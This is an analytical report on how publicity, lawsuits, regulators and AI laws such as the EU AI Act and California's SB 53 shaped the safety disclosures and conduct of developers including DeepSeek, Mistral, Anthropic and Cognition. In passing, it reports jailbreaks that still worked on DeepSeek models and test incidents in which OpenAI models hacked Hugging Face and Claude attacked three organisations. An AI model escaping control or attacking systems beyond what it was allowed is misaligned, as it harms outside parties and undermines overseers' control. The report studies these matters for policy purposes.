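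The government's order kept Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for 19 days, and no protest or ranking has kept a leading model off the market for that long. Because the order applied to the most advanced models, their capability probably attracted the government's attention more than the company's fame did. Anthropic released the models again once the government allowed it, as one would expect if the company had obeyed the order without being persuaded by it.

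### Did cheap demands do better?

A demand counts as cheap in this table if the company could meet it without delaying a product or making it much less useful.

| Developer and demand | Cost of meeting it | Legal force behind it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: publish a safety report with each major model | Low, since it said it had already run the tests | None at first, new laws later | 22 days late in April 2025, same day for Gemini 3 Pro, disputed gap in February 2026 |
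| Google: name outside testers | Low | None | Named several in August 2025 |
| OpenAI: delete Japanese characters on request | Low | Weak, a possible investigation | Complied, according to Japan's digital minister |
| OpenAI: ask permission before using characters | Medium, a less appealing app | Possible copyright suits | Promised something similar, then closed Sora |
| X and xAI: stop Grok undressing real people | Medium, the loss of a popular feature | Strong, large fines and national blocks | Announced limits within three days of Ofcom's case, where the images are illegal |
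| OpenAI: add safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex | Medium, a possible delay | Weak, at most $1 million per violation | Refused, and called its own rule ambiguous |
| Anthropic: restore the promise to pause | High, rivals could overtake it | None | Still unmet in July 2026 |
| Anthropic: drop limits on military use | High, the loss of a central principle | Strong, exclusion from military work | Refused and went to court |
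| Anthropic: withdraw two models | High, lost sales | Strong, a binding order | Complied until the government allowed them back |

The less burdensome demands were more successful. Google and OpenAI at least partly met all three, though these demands had little or no legal force at the time. Among the six more burdensome demands, the clearest concessions came from X, which faced large fines, and from Anthropic when it had no lawful alternative. The Pentagon also had power over Anthropic, but it could only impose consequences for refusing, and Anthropic refused despite them.

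Nine demands are too few for firm conclusions, and the estimates of their burden on developers are rough. The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, might have taken OpenAI's engineers a week or several months, and only OpenAI knows which. Anyone who already knows that a company refused a demand will tend to think it was burdensome. Critics also chose what to ask for, so a campaign group that wants a victory may ask for a document because it expects to get one.

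The easy concessions were also small. Knowing that Apollo Research tested Gemini 2.5 Pro does not make the model any safer. But journalists now know whom to ask about the next one, and they can more easily notice if Google stops naming its testers.

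## What happens when pressure is aimed at a lesser-known developer?

DeepSeek offers the closest thing to a before-and-after test of how fame affects a developer's conduct. In December 2024 hardly anyone outside the industry knew the Chinese company. In January 2025 it released R1, a free model that competed with OpenAI's o1, and millions of people downloaded its app within days. But fame also brought DeepSeek customers, political attention and foreign regulators, and their effects are hard to separate.

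### What DeepSeek disclosed before and after it became famous

DeepSeek made its first safety promises while it was still little known. In December 2024, a month before R1 made it famous, it joined 16 other Chinese companies in signing a set of safety commitments (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*).

DeepSeek later disclosed more about its R1 model. It described R1 in a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about the model's safety and the kinds of data it was trained on. It also revealed that training R1 had cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model,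 but it did not publish the training data.

Some of the new information was unflattering. DeepSeek tested R1 and the earlier V3 with standard benchmarks and its own methods, and reported that open models were especially vulnerable to malicious attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on the *Nature* paper, called the safety evaluation very thorough but objected that all the tests were static, while real attackers keep changing their approach until something works.

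The reviewers had an advantage that campaigners usually lack, because DeepSeek wanted to publish in *Nature* and they could help block it. DeepSeek also had much less to lose by adding a safety section than by being rejected. Its fame may have made the journal more interested in the paper, but there is no sign that bad publicity led to the added section.

It is harder to show that the models became safer. People had easily bypassed the safeguards of a DeepSeek model older than R1, and it reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine. After DeepSeek became famous, NIST, the American standards institute, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, and reported that the DeepSeek models had security shortcomings and gave censored answers. President Trump's AI plan had required the institute to evaluate Chinese models, so the work had a political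 purpose as well as a technical one. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that an older, publicly known method of bypassing the safeguards still worked unchanged on the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

DeepSeek also left the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey unanswered and has still published no safety framework.

### How DeepSeek answered South Korea and Italy

South Korea won the most concessions from DeepSeek. Its privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, began investigating in February 2025. It found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to at least three companies in China and one in the United States without clear consent, according to CADE's *Privacy violations*. What users typed into the chatbot went to one of these companies, Volcano Engine, a cloud service linked to ByteDance.

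DeepSeek admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law, and it halted new downloads in February. On 10 April, two weeks before the regulator published its findings, it stopped sending users' prompts to Volcano Engine. It also fixed several security flaws and added age checks, because it had lacked safeguards for children under 14, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

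On 24 April the regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had transferred, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. If DeepSeek accepted these recommendations within ten days, they would count as a formal order, and the company would have to report back within 60 days (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025).

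The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted part of the recommendations. On 28 April the company published a revised privacy policy with a Korean version, and the app returned to Korean stores. The regulator closed the case on 27 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

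DeepSeek responded very differently to Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante. It removed its app from Italian stores on 29 January 2025. The next day it told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data (Garante, 2025). The order, Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), cites a criminal penalty and administrative fines for disobeying it.

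DeepSeek doesn't seem to have fully obeyed the Garante's order. In April 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate case about what DeepSeek told its Italian users, and the resulting settlement requires the company to recognise those users by their internet addresses. That requirement would have made little sense if Italians could no longer use the website. Unless the Garante had eased its restriction by then, DeepSeek was probably still handling data it had been ordered not to handle.

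The difference may come from what each regulator could offer. DeepSeek could get back into Korean app stores by making mostly cheap changes. In Italy it had already withdrawn its app, and a fine is hard to collect from a company that has no office in the country and denies that the law applies. DeepSeek may also have become better at dealing with regulators. In January it was answering the Garante within days of becoming famous, while in September it sent representatives to a formal hearing at the competition authority.

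### Three companies and one Italian demand

The competition authority's case is close to a fair test of whether fame matters, because the authority made much the same demand of three companies at about the same time. It wanted DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn Italian users about hallucinations, which are false statements by chatbots that sound convincing. Mistral is well known in France but not in most other countries. Nova AI is a little-known Turkish service that does not train frontier models and sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others.

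The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced on 30 April 2026 that DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI had all agreed to binding changes. It closed the cases without finding that anyone had broken the law. The dates below come from PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026).

| Company | Case opened | Days until its first offer | Days until the authority accepted | What it promised besides warnings in Italian |
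|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2 April 2025 | 166 | 258 | To translate its terms and invest in reducing hallucinations |
| Mistral | 3 June 2025 | 56 | 259 | To translate its whole website |
| Nova AI | 30 May 2025 | 182 | 326 | To make clear that it only resells access to other companies' models |

Fame made no difference to whether these companies gave in to pressure. The least-known company took the longest to settle, but it also had to answer an extra complaint. Mistral made the first offer, perhaps because a French company can't plausibly claim that European law doesn't apply to it.

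Meeting the demand was cheap compared with the possible penalties for refusing. A company that breaks its commitments risks a fine of up to €10 million, and repeated breaches can lead to a 30-day suspension of business. If a warning banner costs €50,000 to design, translate and install, a 1% chance of the maximum fine is enough to justify it under the decision rule described earlier, even without counting reputation or press coverage.

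The warnings are a real change, since DeepSeek had previously displayed only a note that answers were "for reference only", with no Italian translation, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations is much harder to judge, because the company only has to report the steps it has taken and doesn't have to show that its chatbot makes fewer mistakes. It said it would filter its training data, train its models on specially written questions and answers, and let them consult reliable sources.

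Fame probably affected when the authority took an interest in DeepSeek. Italians had been able to use the company's website since November 2023, but the authority didn't open its case until 17 months later, soon after the app became famous. But a regulator that watches what companies sell to consumers can also find obscure ones. The authority reached Nova AI without any such burst of publicity, and it opened the Mistral case five days after the company began promoting its chatbot with an Italian telecoms firm.

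### Why Chinese developers may answer to Beijing first

When South Korean ministries and companies restricted DeepSeek in February 2025, Chinese officials spoke publicly about international cooperation, but DeepSeek itself had issued no statement, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy emphasizes AI cooperation following DeepSeek debate* (2025). Though silent in public, the company was dealing with the Korean regulator at the time.

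Chinese developers have good reason to heed their own government more than foreign critics. The safety commitments DeepSeek signed in December 2024 came from an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and a think tank within the ministry announced them. Singer points out that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations became the foundation of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs the alliance's pledge may therefore be preparing for a law, and foreign campaign groups have no comparable leverage.

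The Chinese and Seoul commitments have a lot in common, and some of the wording is identical. Under both, companies agree to attack their own models to find severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal safety teams. Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

The main difference is that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and the steps a company will take if a model crosses them. The Chinese commitments put more weight on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and include a promise about open-source releases, an area where Chinese companies are especially strong. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to the Chinese government, which wanted AI to help the economy and was trying to reassure companies after an earlier crackdown on technology firms.

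So a Chinese developer could keep its promises at home without writing the kind of document Western critics look for. That may partly explain why Chinese companies publish fewer frameworks than Western ones, but it doesn't excuse Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, which also signed the Seoul commitments. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the 2024 summit, but only Z.ai signed then.

The Chinese commitments reappeared in July 2025, slightly longer and with marginally more emphasis on international cooperation, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Both versions are only promises and don't show what the companies do in practice.

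The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited much of the Chinese companies' safety performance to Chinese regulation, but thought that leaving the most serious risks entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity". That criticism seems fair for dangers no regulator has addressed. Where Chinese rules are strict, though, a company that obeys them may behave more safely than one that writes an ambitious framework and later weakens it.

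The Korean case also limits how far loyalty to Beijing can explain a company's conduct. DeepSeek changed its product for a foreign government when it wanted access to that country's market. Nothing suggests that Chinese officials objected, though, so a foreign demand that conflicted with a Chinese one would be a harder test.

### Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun

No foreign privacy regulator appears to have issued a similar order in those months against Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun, another Chinese developer. The regulators were protecting people who used an app, and DeepSeek's was the popular one. If R1's abilities had worried them, they might have acted against Moonshot too, because it released a reasoning model at about the same time as R1. Singer describes both companies' models as competitors to OpenAI's o1.

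These three companies make a rough comparison group for DeepSeek. Neither they nor DeepSeek had a safety framework among the 12 that Zhu collected in 2026, so by this measure DeepSeek's sudden fame made no visible difference. But DeepSeek did explain more about R1's safety in *Nature*, and it is the only one of the four known to have changed its product because of pressure from foreign regulators.

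Moonshot drew wide attention in July 2026, when it launched Kimi K3 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, soon announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) says this followed speculation that Moonshot had used American companies' technology to train K3. The suspected method was distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a rival's model.

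Sanctions could hurt Moonshot far more than a bad grade in an index. But the American complaint was about copying and national security, and Moonshot could satisfy it without running any more safety tests. The investigation is therefore a poor test of whether visibility makes a developer more careful. It does show that an obscure company can attract a powerful government's attention once its model is good enough, with little help from campaigners or consumers.

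### Mistral and its reply to critics

Critics have named Mistral repeatedly since it failed to publish the framework it promised in Seoul. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) listed it with Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fully met their commitments. xAI later published a full framework, but Mistral published nothing.

Mistral did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey either. It responded only when Axios asked about its failing grade, saying that businesses using its open-weight models can add their own safety controls. It added that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone would be risky, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that power.

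This is partly right, since a hospital and a games studio need different controls, and each knows its own users better than Mistral does. Researchers can also study an open-weight model without its maker's permission, which is an advantage over a closed one.

The argument for leaving safety controls to customers fails when the customer intends harm. If a criminal downloads a model to write malicious software, that criminal is also responsible for adding the safety controls. Only Mistral can test for that kind of misuse before anyone else has the model.

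It also doesn't cover everything Mistral makes. The company runs its own chatbot, Le Chat, and decides what users see there. In the Italian case, it promised to put a warning on Le Chat's website within one day of the authority's approval and in the app within a week. By the time of the 2025 Transparency Index, Mistral's main model was no longer open-weight, so customers could not take full control of it.

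DeepSeek also shows that a developer can release a model's weights and still test the model and report the results. It released R1's weights and published an evaluation of its safety. Mistral could do the same while leaving the final controls to its customers.

Mistral has therefore changed its product for a regulator and argued with or ignored everyone else. Its fame in France hasn't helped its critics much. French consumers may know the name without knowing that Mistral made a promise in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute also says the company's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI, so admitting that it needed a framework would be more awkward for Mistral than for a company that often warns about them.

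### What pressure can do after a model can be downloaded

By September 2025 people had downloaded DeepSeek's R1 model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Scientific American. If each download was a separate copy and DeepSeek persuaded 90% of the owners to switch to a safer version, more than a million copies of the old one would remain. The number of copies in use is unknown, since some people download a model several times and others never run it. But the people a safer version is meant to stop want the unsafe one, and they will keep it.

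South Korea and Italy won changes to DeepSeek's own app and website. Someone who runs R1 on their own computer never sees the Italian warning or the Korean age check. They also don't need DeepSeek's new privacy policy, because their prompts never leave the computer. Downloading a model can solve a privacy problem while making dangerous use harder to prevent.

Other companies can also build on a model after its maker has lost control of it. LLM Reference's *SWE-2 Models by Cognition* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Cognition, the American start-up that makes the coding agent Devin, launched a model it had made by further training Kimi K3. That was less than two months after K3 appeared and the Treasury announced its investigation. If critics persuaded Moonshot to change K3's safeguards now, Cognition would not have to change its own model.

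Pressure can still matter at several points, but it works best before release, when a developer can test a model, delay it or keep the weights private. After release, critics can ask for better tests of the next model, so DeepSeek's *Nature* paper may be useful even though it came eight months after R1. They can also press the companies that host the model or build products with it. Cognition can change Devin at any time, and its customers may care how it tests the product.

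### A campaign against Cognition

The Midas Project began its campaign for a safety-testing policy at Cognition on 13 June 2024, with Johnston's *Announcing The Midas Project* (2024). Cognition had not replied to the group's emails. The start-up had raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of $2 billion within about a year of its founding. The campaign relied on a petition, social media posts and messages to people who might influence the company.

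Cognition published its first acceptable use policy on 4 September 2024, 83 days after the announcement. The current version, Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), forbids customers to write malware, run phishing attacks or spy on people, and encourages them to have a human review Devin's code. These rules are for users, but the Midas Project had asked how Cognition would test Devin. The policy doesn't mention the campaign, and a company starting to sell a product more widely would need a use policy anyway.

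There is also little sign that Cognition later supplied what the campaigners wanted. The MIT AI Agent Index's *Devin* entry lists the developer's safety policies as "Unknown" and its safety evaluations as "None". The entry names OpenAI's o1 as one of the models behind Devin, so it describes an early version. Cognition may also have tested the product without telling anyone.

Cognition is one of many developers that disclose little about safety. A later edition of the index covered 30 AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Of the 13 with the highest levels of autonomy, only four disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A company has little reason to fear that disclosing nothing will make it stand out when most of its competitors do the same.

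One reader of *Announcing The Midas Project* doubted that a public campaign would work on a company that sells to other businesses. The reader thought AI companies worried more about regulation and losing staff than about their public image, so campaigners should approach employees, investors and officials. Johnston replied that animal-welfare groups had done very well against suppliers that the public hardly knew. A tracker of their campaigns listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors.

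Those suppliers had customers such as universities, whose students cared about animals and could complain about the food they were served. Devin's customers are software companies, and the people who use their software can't know whether Devin wrote it, let alone how Cognition tested Devin. The comparison with food therefore holds only if some buyers would ask about this, such as banks or government departments that worry about insecure code.

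Cognition is the clearest case of silence among these companies, because someone asked it directly for a specific document. The Midas Project was new and small at the time, and nobody has shown that a larger campaign would also have failed.

### Character.AI's concessions and bankruptcy

Character.AI, a smaller company that does not build frontier models, changed its product under heavier pressure. Many teenagers used its chatbots, which play fictional characters. Families sued the company over the deaths of underage users, and the press covered the cases widely. In late 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

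This was a much bigger concession than a warning banner or a new policy, since it shut young people out of the product's main feature. The lawsuits probably mattered more than embarrassment, because each new case could cost the company money and leaving the feature open to minors would have exposed it to more of them. Reporters and lawyers reinforced each other, so their effects can't be cleanly separated.

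Character.AI declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Losing young users and paying lawyers may have contributed, but companion chatbots are also expensive to run and face many competitors. The bankruptcy does not show that safety measures ruined the company, or that campaigners can expect to close a company this way.

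The dispute continued despite the bankruptcy. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. In its announcement of the auction, the company said the service would continue and adults' data would transfer with it, but the accounts and data of people under 18 would not.

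The attorneys general thus seem to have got part of what they wanted from a company that was disappearing. But Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, sold for about 3% of that, so anyone with a claim against it would have had difficulty collecting a large jury award.

### Who was looking?

Cognition did not answer the emails it was sent, and DeepSeek and Mistral ignored the surveys they received. Several other developers may never have been asked anything. The table shows which of the main public checks included each company.

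| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, 2025 | Finke and Casper's audit of bias | Known case by a foreign regulator or government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes | Italy and South Korea |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | Italy |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | United States, over copying |
| MiniMax | No | No | No | None known |
| StepFun | No | No | No | None known |
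| Cognition | No | No | No | None known |

MiniMax's missing framework is a documented failure, though less conspicuous than Mistral's. StepFun never signed the Seoul commitments and appears in none of these checks. Foreign readers would see no news whether it tests its models carefully or hardly at all.

English-language sources also miss much of what happens in China. If a Chinese ministry told StepFun to delay a model, and StepFun obeyed, neither would have much reason to announce it abroad. An outsider would then wrongly conclude that nobody had pressed StepFun and that it had never changed.

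## Do laws reach the companies that publicity misses?

As far as outsiders know, StepFun has faced no campaign, ranking or foreign regulator, but a law could still bind it. The European Union (EU) and California both regulate AI developers mainly by how much computation they use to train a model, which doesn't depend on how well known they are.

### What the EU requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. This threshold is low enough that by July 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much computation, and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model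 or not*.

Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts free open-source models from some of the documentation requirements, unless they pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, 2025), and the Commission can also designate other models as posing it. Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft.

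These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, so a company with annual sales of €5 million could be fined three times that amount.

### What California requires

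California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

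Only "large" developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The fines of up to $1 million per violation apply to large developers too, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

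The revenue test spares small companies the cost of paperwork, but the companies it covers are again mostly prominent ones. A start-up that raised $2 billion, trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned $40 million from it would have to report an accident. But it would not need a safety framework or face a fine, even though its model could be as dangerous as Google's.

### Which developers are covered?

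Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so the table below relies on their documents and the strength of their models. "Yes" means there is little doubt. All the developers except Cognition clearly have models above the EU's lower threshold. The last column shows who signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

| Developer | Visibility | EU systemic-risk duties | California's duties for all frontier developers | California's framework duty and fines | Signed the EU code? |
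|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well known | Yes | Yes | Yes | In full |
| Google | Well known | Yes | Yes | Yes | In full |
| Anthropic | Well known in the US | Yes | Yes | Yes | In full |
| Meta | Well known | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
| xAI | Known mainly through Grok | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only |
| Mistral | Lesser-known outside France | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | In full |
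| Alibaba | Lesser-known outside China | Probably | Unclear | Unclear, but its revenue is high enough | No |
| DeepSeek | Borderline in the US | Unclear for its newest models | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Moonshot | Lesser-known | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Cognition | Lesser-known | Unclear, as it builds on others' models | Probably not | Probably not | No |

The unclear cases are all lesser-known or borderline companies. A regulator must find out how much computation Moonshot used before applying the law to it, and only Moonshot knows that figure.

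Efficient training can also keep a capable model below the thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying a model's active parameters by the number of word fragments it trained on, and then by six. DeepSeek has reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for V3, the base model for R1. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Turning V3 into R1 added only about 5%. R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, was therefore well below the EU threshold and at about a thirtieth of California's.

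More little-known developers will probably cross the EU's threshold for stricter duties as they train larger models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, and that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it. If the Commission raised it, the stricter duties would again fall mainly on the largest developers.

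### Who signed the EU code?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The ones not in the table are Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Cohere, Writer, ServiceNow, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Linagora, Open Hippo and Pleias.

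Only six of the 21 signatories are well known, so lesser-known companies signed too. But the safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk, so a small firm that signs all three chapters may be promising little beyond paperwork it is already required to do.

A developer's nationality is a better predictor than its fame of whether it signed the code. No Chinese developer signed, while almost all the leading American ones did, at least in part. The exception is Meta, which still has to obey the Act and did sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content.

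Mistral signed the code. As Zhu explains, the code requires developers of systemic-risk models to have a safety framework and to give the Commission's AI Office each update within five business days. If Mistral has such a model, it may have given officials the framework it never published. The rankings would not reflect this, because they depend mostly on public documents.

### Whom have regulators pursued?

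The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Borak's report appeared before the 29th.

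Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 others had received questions about copyright and training data. She confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

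The copyright requests are the best evidence that a law can reach companies publicity misses. Mondaq reports that the requests went to companies that had published no summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Officials could check whether a company had published a summary even if no journalist had written about it. The 11 campaigns of 2025 and 2026 described earlier targeted only five developers. Even if all five received requests, at least 25 other recipients had not been targeted by those campaigns.

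The Commission did not name the recipients, so the requests put no public pressure on them. Their competitors also learned less from the requests than the neighbours of fined American workplaces learned from a press release. Some developers received no questions because they were already in close talks with officials, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

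The next step is likely to involve two of the most prominent companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. People quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both, perhaps in December. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information.

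Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act applies once such a model escapes and affects the EU market (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A little-known developer that kept quiet about a similar escape might never face a case. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models, so an employee or a customer could report such a developer without help from the press.

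Staffing is the main limit on how far regulators can look beyond the leading companies. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's model-evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Campaigners such as Chloé Touzet of SaferAI also want regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). This makes sense if those models are the most dangerous, but it would leave obscure developers facing little more than a letter about missing paperwork.

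California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 against anyone, famous or obscure.

### Did legal deadlines produce the documents?

The July 2026 AI Safety Index observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Frameworks prompted by the deadlines should cluster just before them, while frameworks prompted by criticism should follow it and address what the critics asked for. The dates below come from Zhu's collection.

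| Developer and document | Date | Distance from a legal date | Earlier criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, new compliance framework | 19 December 2025 | 13 days before SB 53 took effect | No prominent demand for one |
| xAI, revised and renamed framework | 30 December 2025 | 2 days before SB 53 took effect | Missing report on Grok 4, summer 2025 |
| Microsoft, revised framework | February 2026 | One to two months after SB 53 took effect | None prominent |
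| Meta, new framework | 7 April 2026 | 96 days after SB 53, 117 before EU enforcement | D in the winter 2025 index |
| Google DeepMind, revised framework | 17 April 2026 | 107 days before EU enforcement | Deep Think complaint, February 2026 |
| OpenAI, new governance framework | 28 May 2026 | 66 days before EU enforcement | GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, February 2026 |
| xAI, revised framework | 30 June 2026 | 33 days before EU enforcement | Grok images, January 2026 |
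| Naver, revised framework | 7 July 2026 | 26 days before EU enforcement | None prominent |
| Anthropic, revised compliance framework | 24 July 2026 | 9 days before EU enforcement | Dropped promise to pause, February 2026 |

The two December documents fit the legal explanation very well. Anthropic's compliance framework follows California's SB 53 almost word for word on how the company must explain changes, and xAI gave its document the name the law uses. Microsoft wrote in its list of changes that it had adjusted its review schedule "to align with regulatory obligations".

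Meta and Google DeepMind published more than three months from either deadline, so the deadlines don't explain their timing well. OpenAI's document could fit either explanation. Anthropic's July revision changed the threshold for AI that automates research, but it did not restore the promise to pause, which critics wanted back.

Neither explanation accounts for the many companies that published frameworks shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025, when no law yet required them. But the EU had already adopted the AI Act, so some of those companies may have been preparing for it.

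The legal deadlines also weakened some promises. Microsoft reduced its discussions of possible improvements to its framework from every six months to every twelve, the minimum frequency under both sets of rules. In June 2026 xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with a general statement about acceptable "systemic risk", a term from EU law. The same revision weakened 24 existing commitments and strengthened ten.

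SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes within 30 days, but unannounced changes did not become rarer after it took effect. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly announce 60% of changes before 2026 and 67% afterwards, although this compares only five revisions before with three after.

The laws have not yet added any developer to the 12 with a public framework. They seem to have changed what developers with existing frameworks wrote and when they published it, but by June they had not led DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral to publish one, which the Future of Life Institute urged all four to do. EU enforcement began only in August 2026, so this may change.

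### Did publicity help to produce the laws?

If public alarm about famous companies leads to laws that bind all developers, publicity eventually affects the obscure ones too. The clearest signs of this come from 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for similar incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November, the state proposed broader legislation that included safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

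Something similar may have happened in Europe after the Grok scandal. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban applies to every company, including those that made such systems without publicity.

These events came too late to explain why the original laws passed. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Well-known companies also used their influence to weaken legislation. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after the technology industry objected, and its successor left out third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

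OpenAI opposed the 2024 bill, so its request for a stronger law is a change of position. Embarrassment over the attack may explain the change, but a company that already has to improve its monitoring also benefits if its rivals must pay for the same work. Rivals that train their models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would still be exempt unless California also lowered that threshold.
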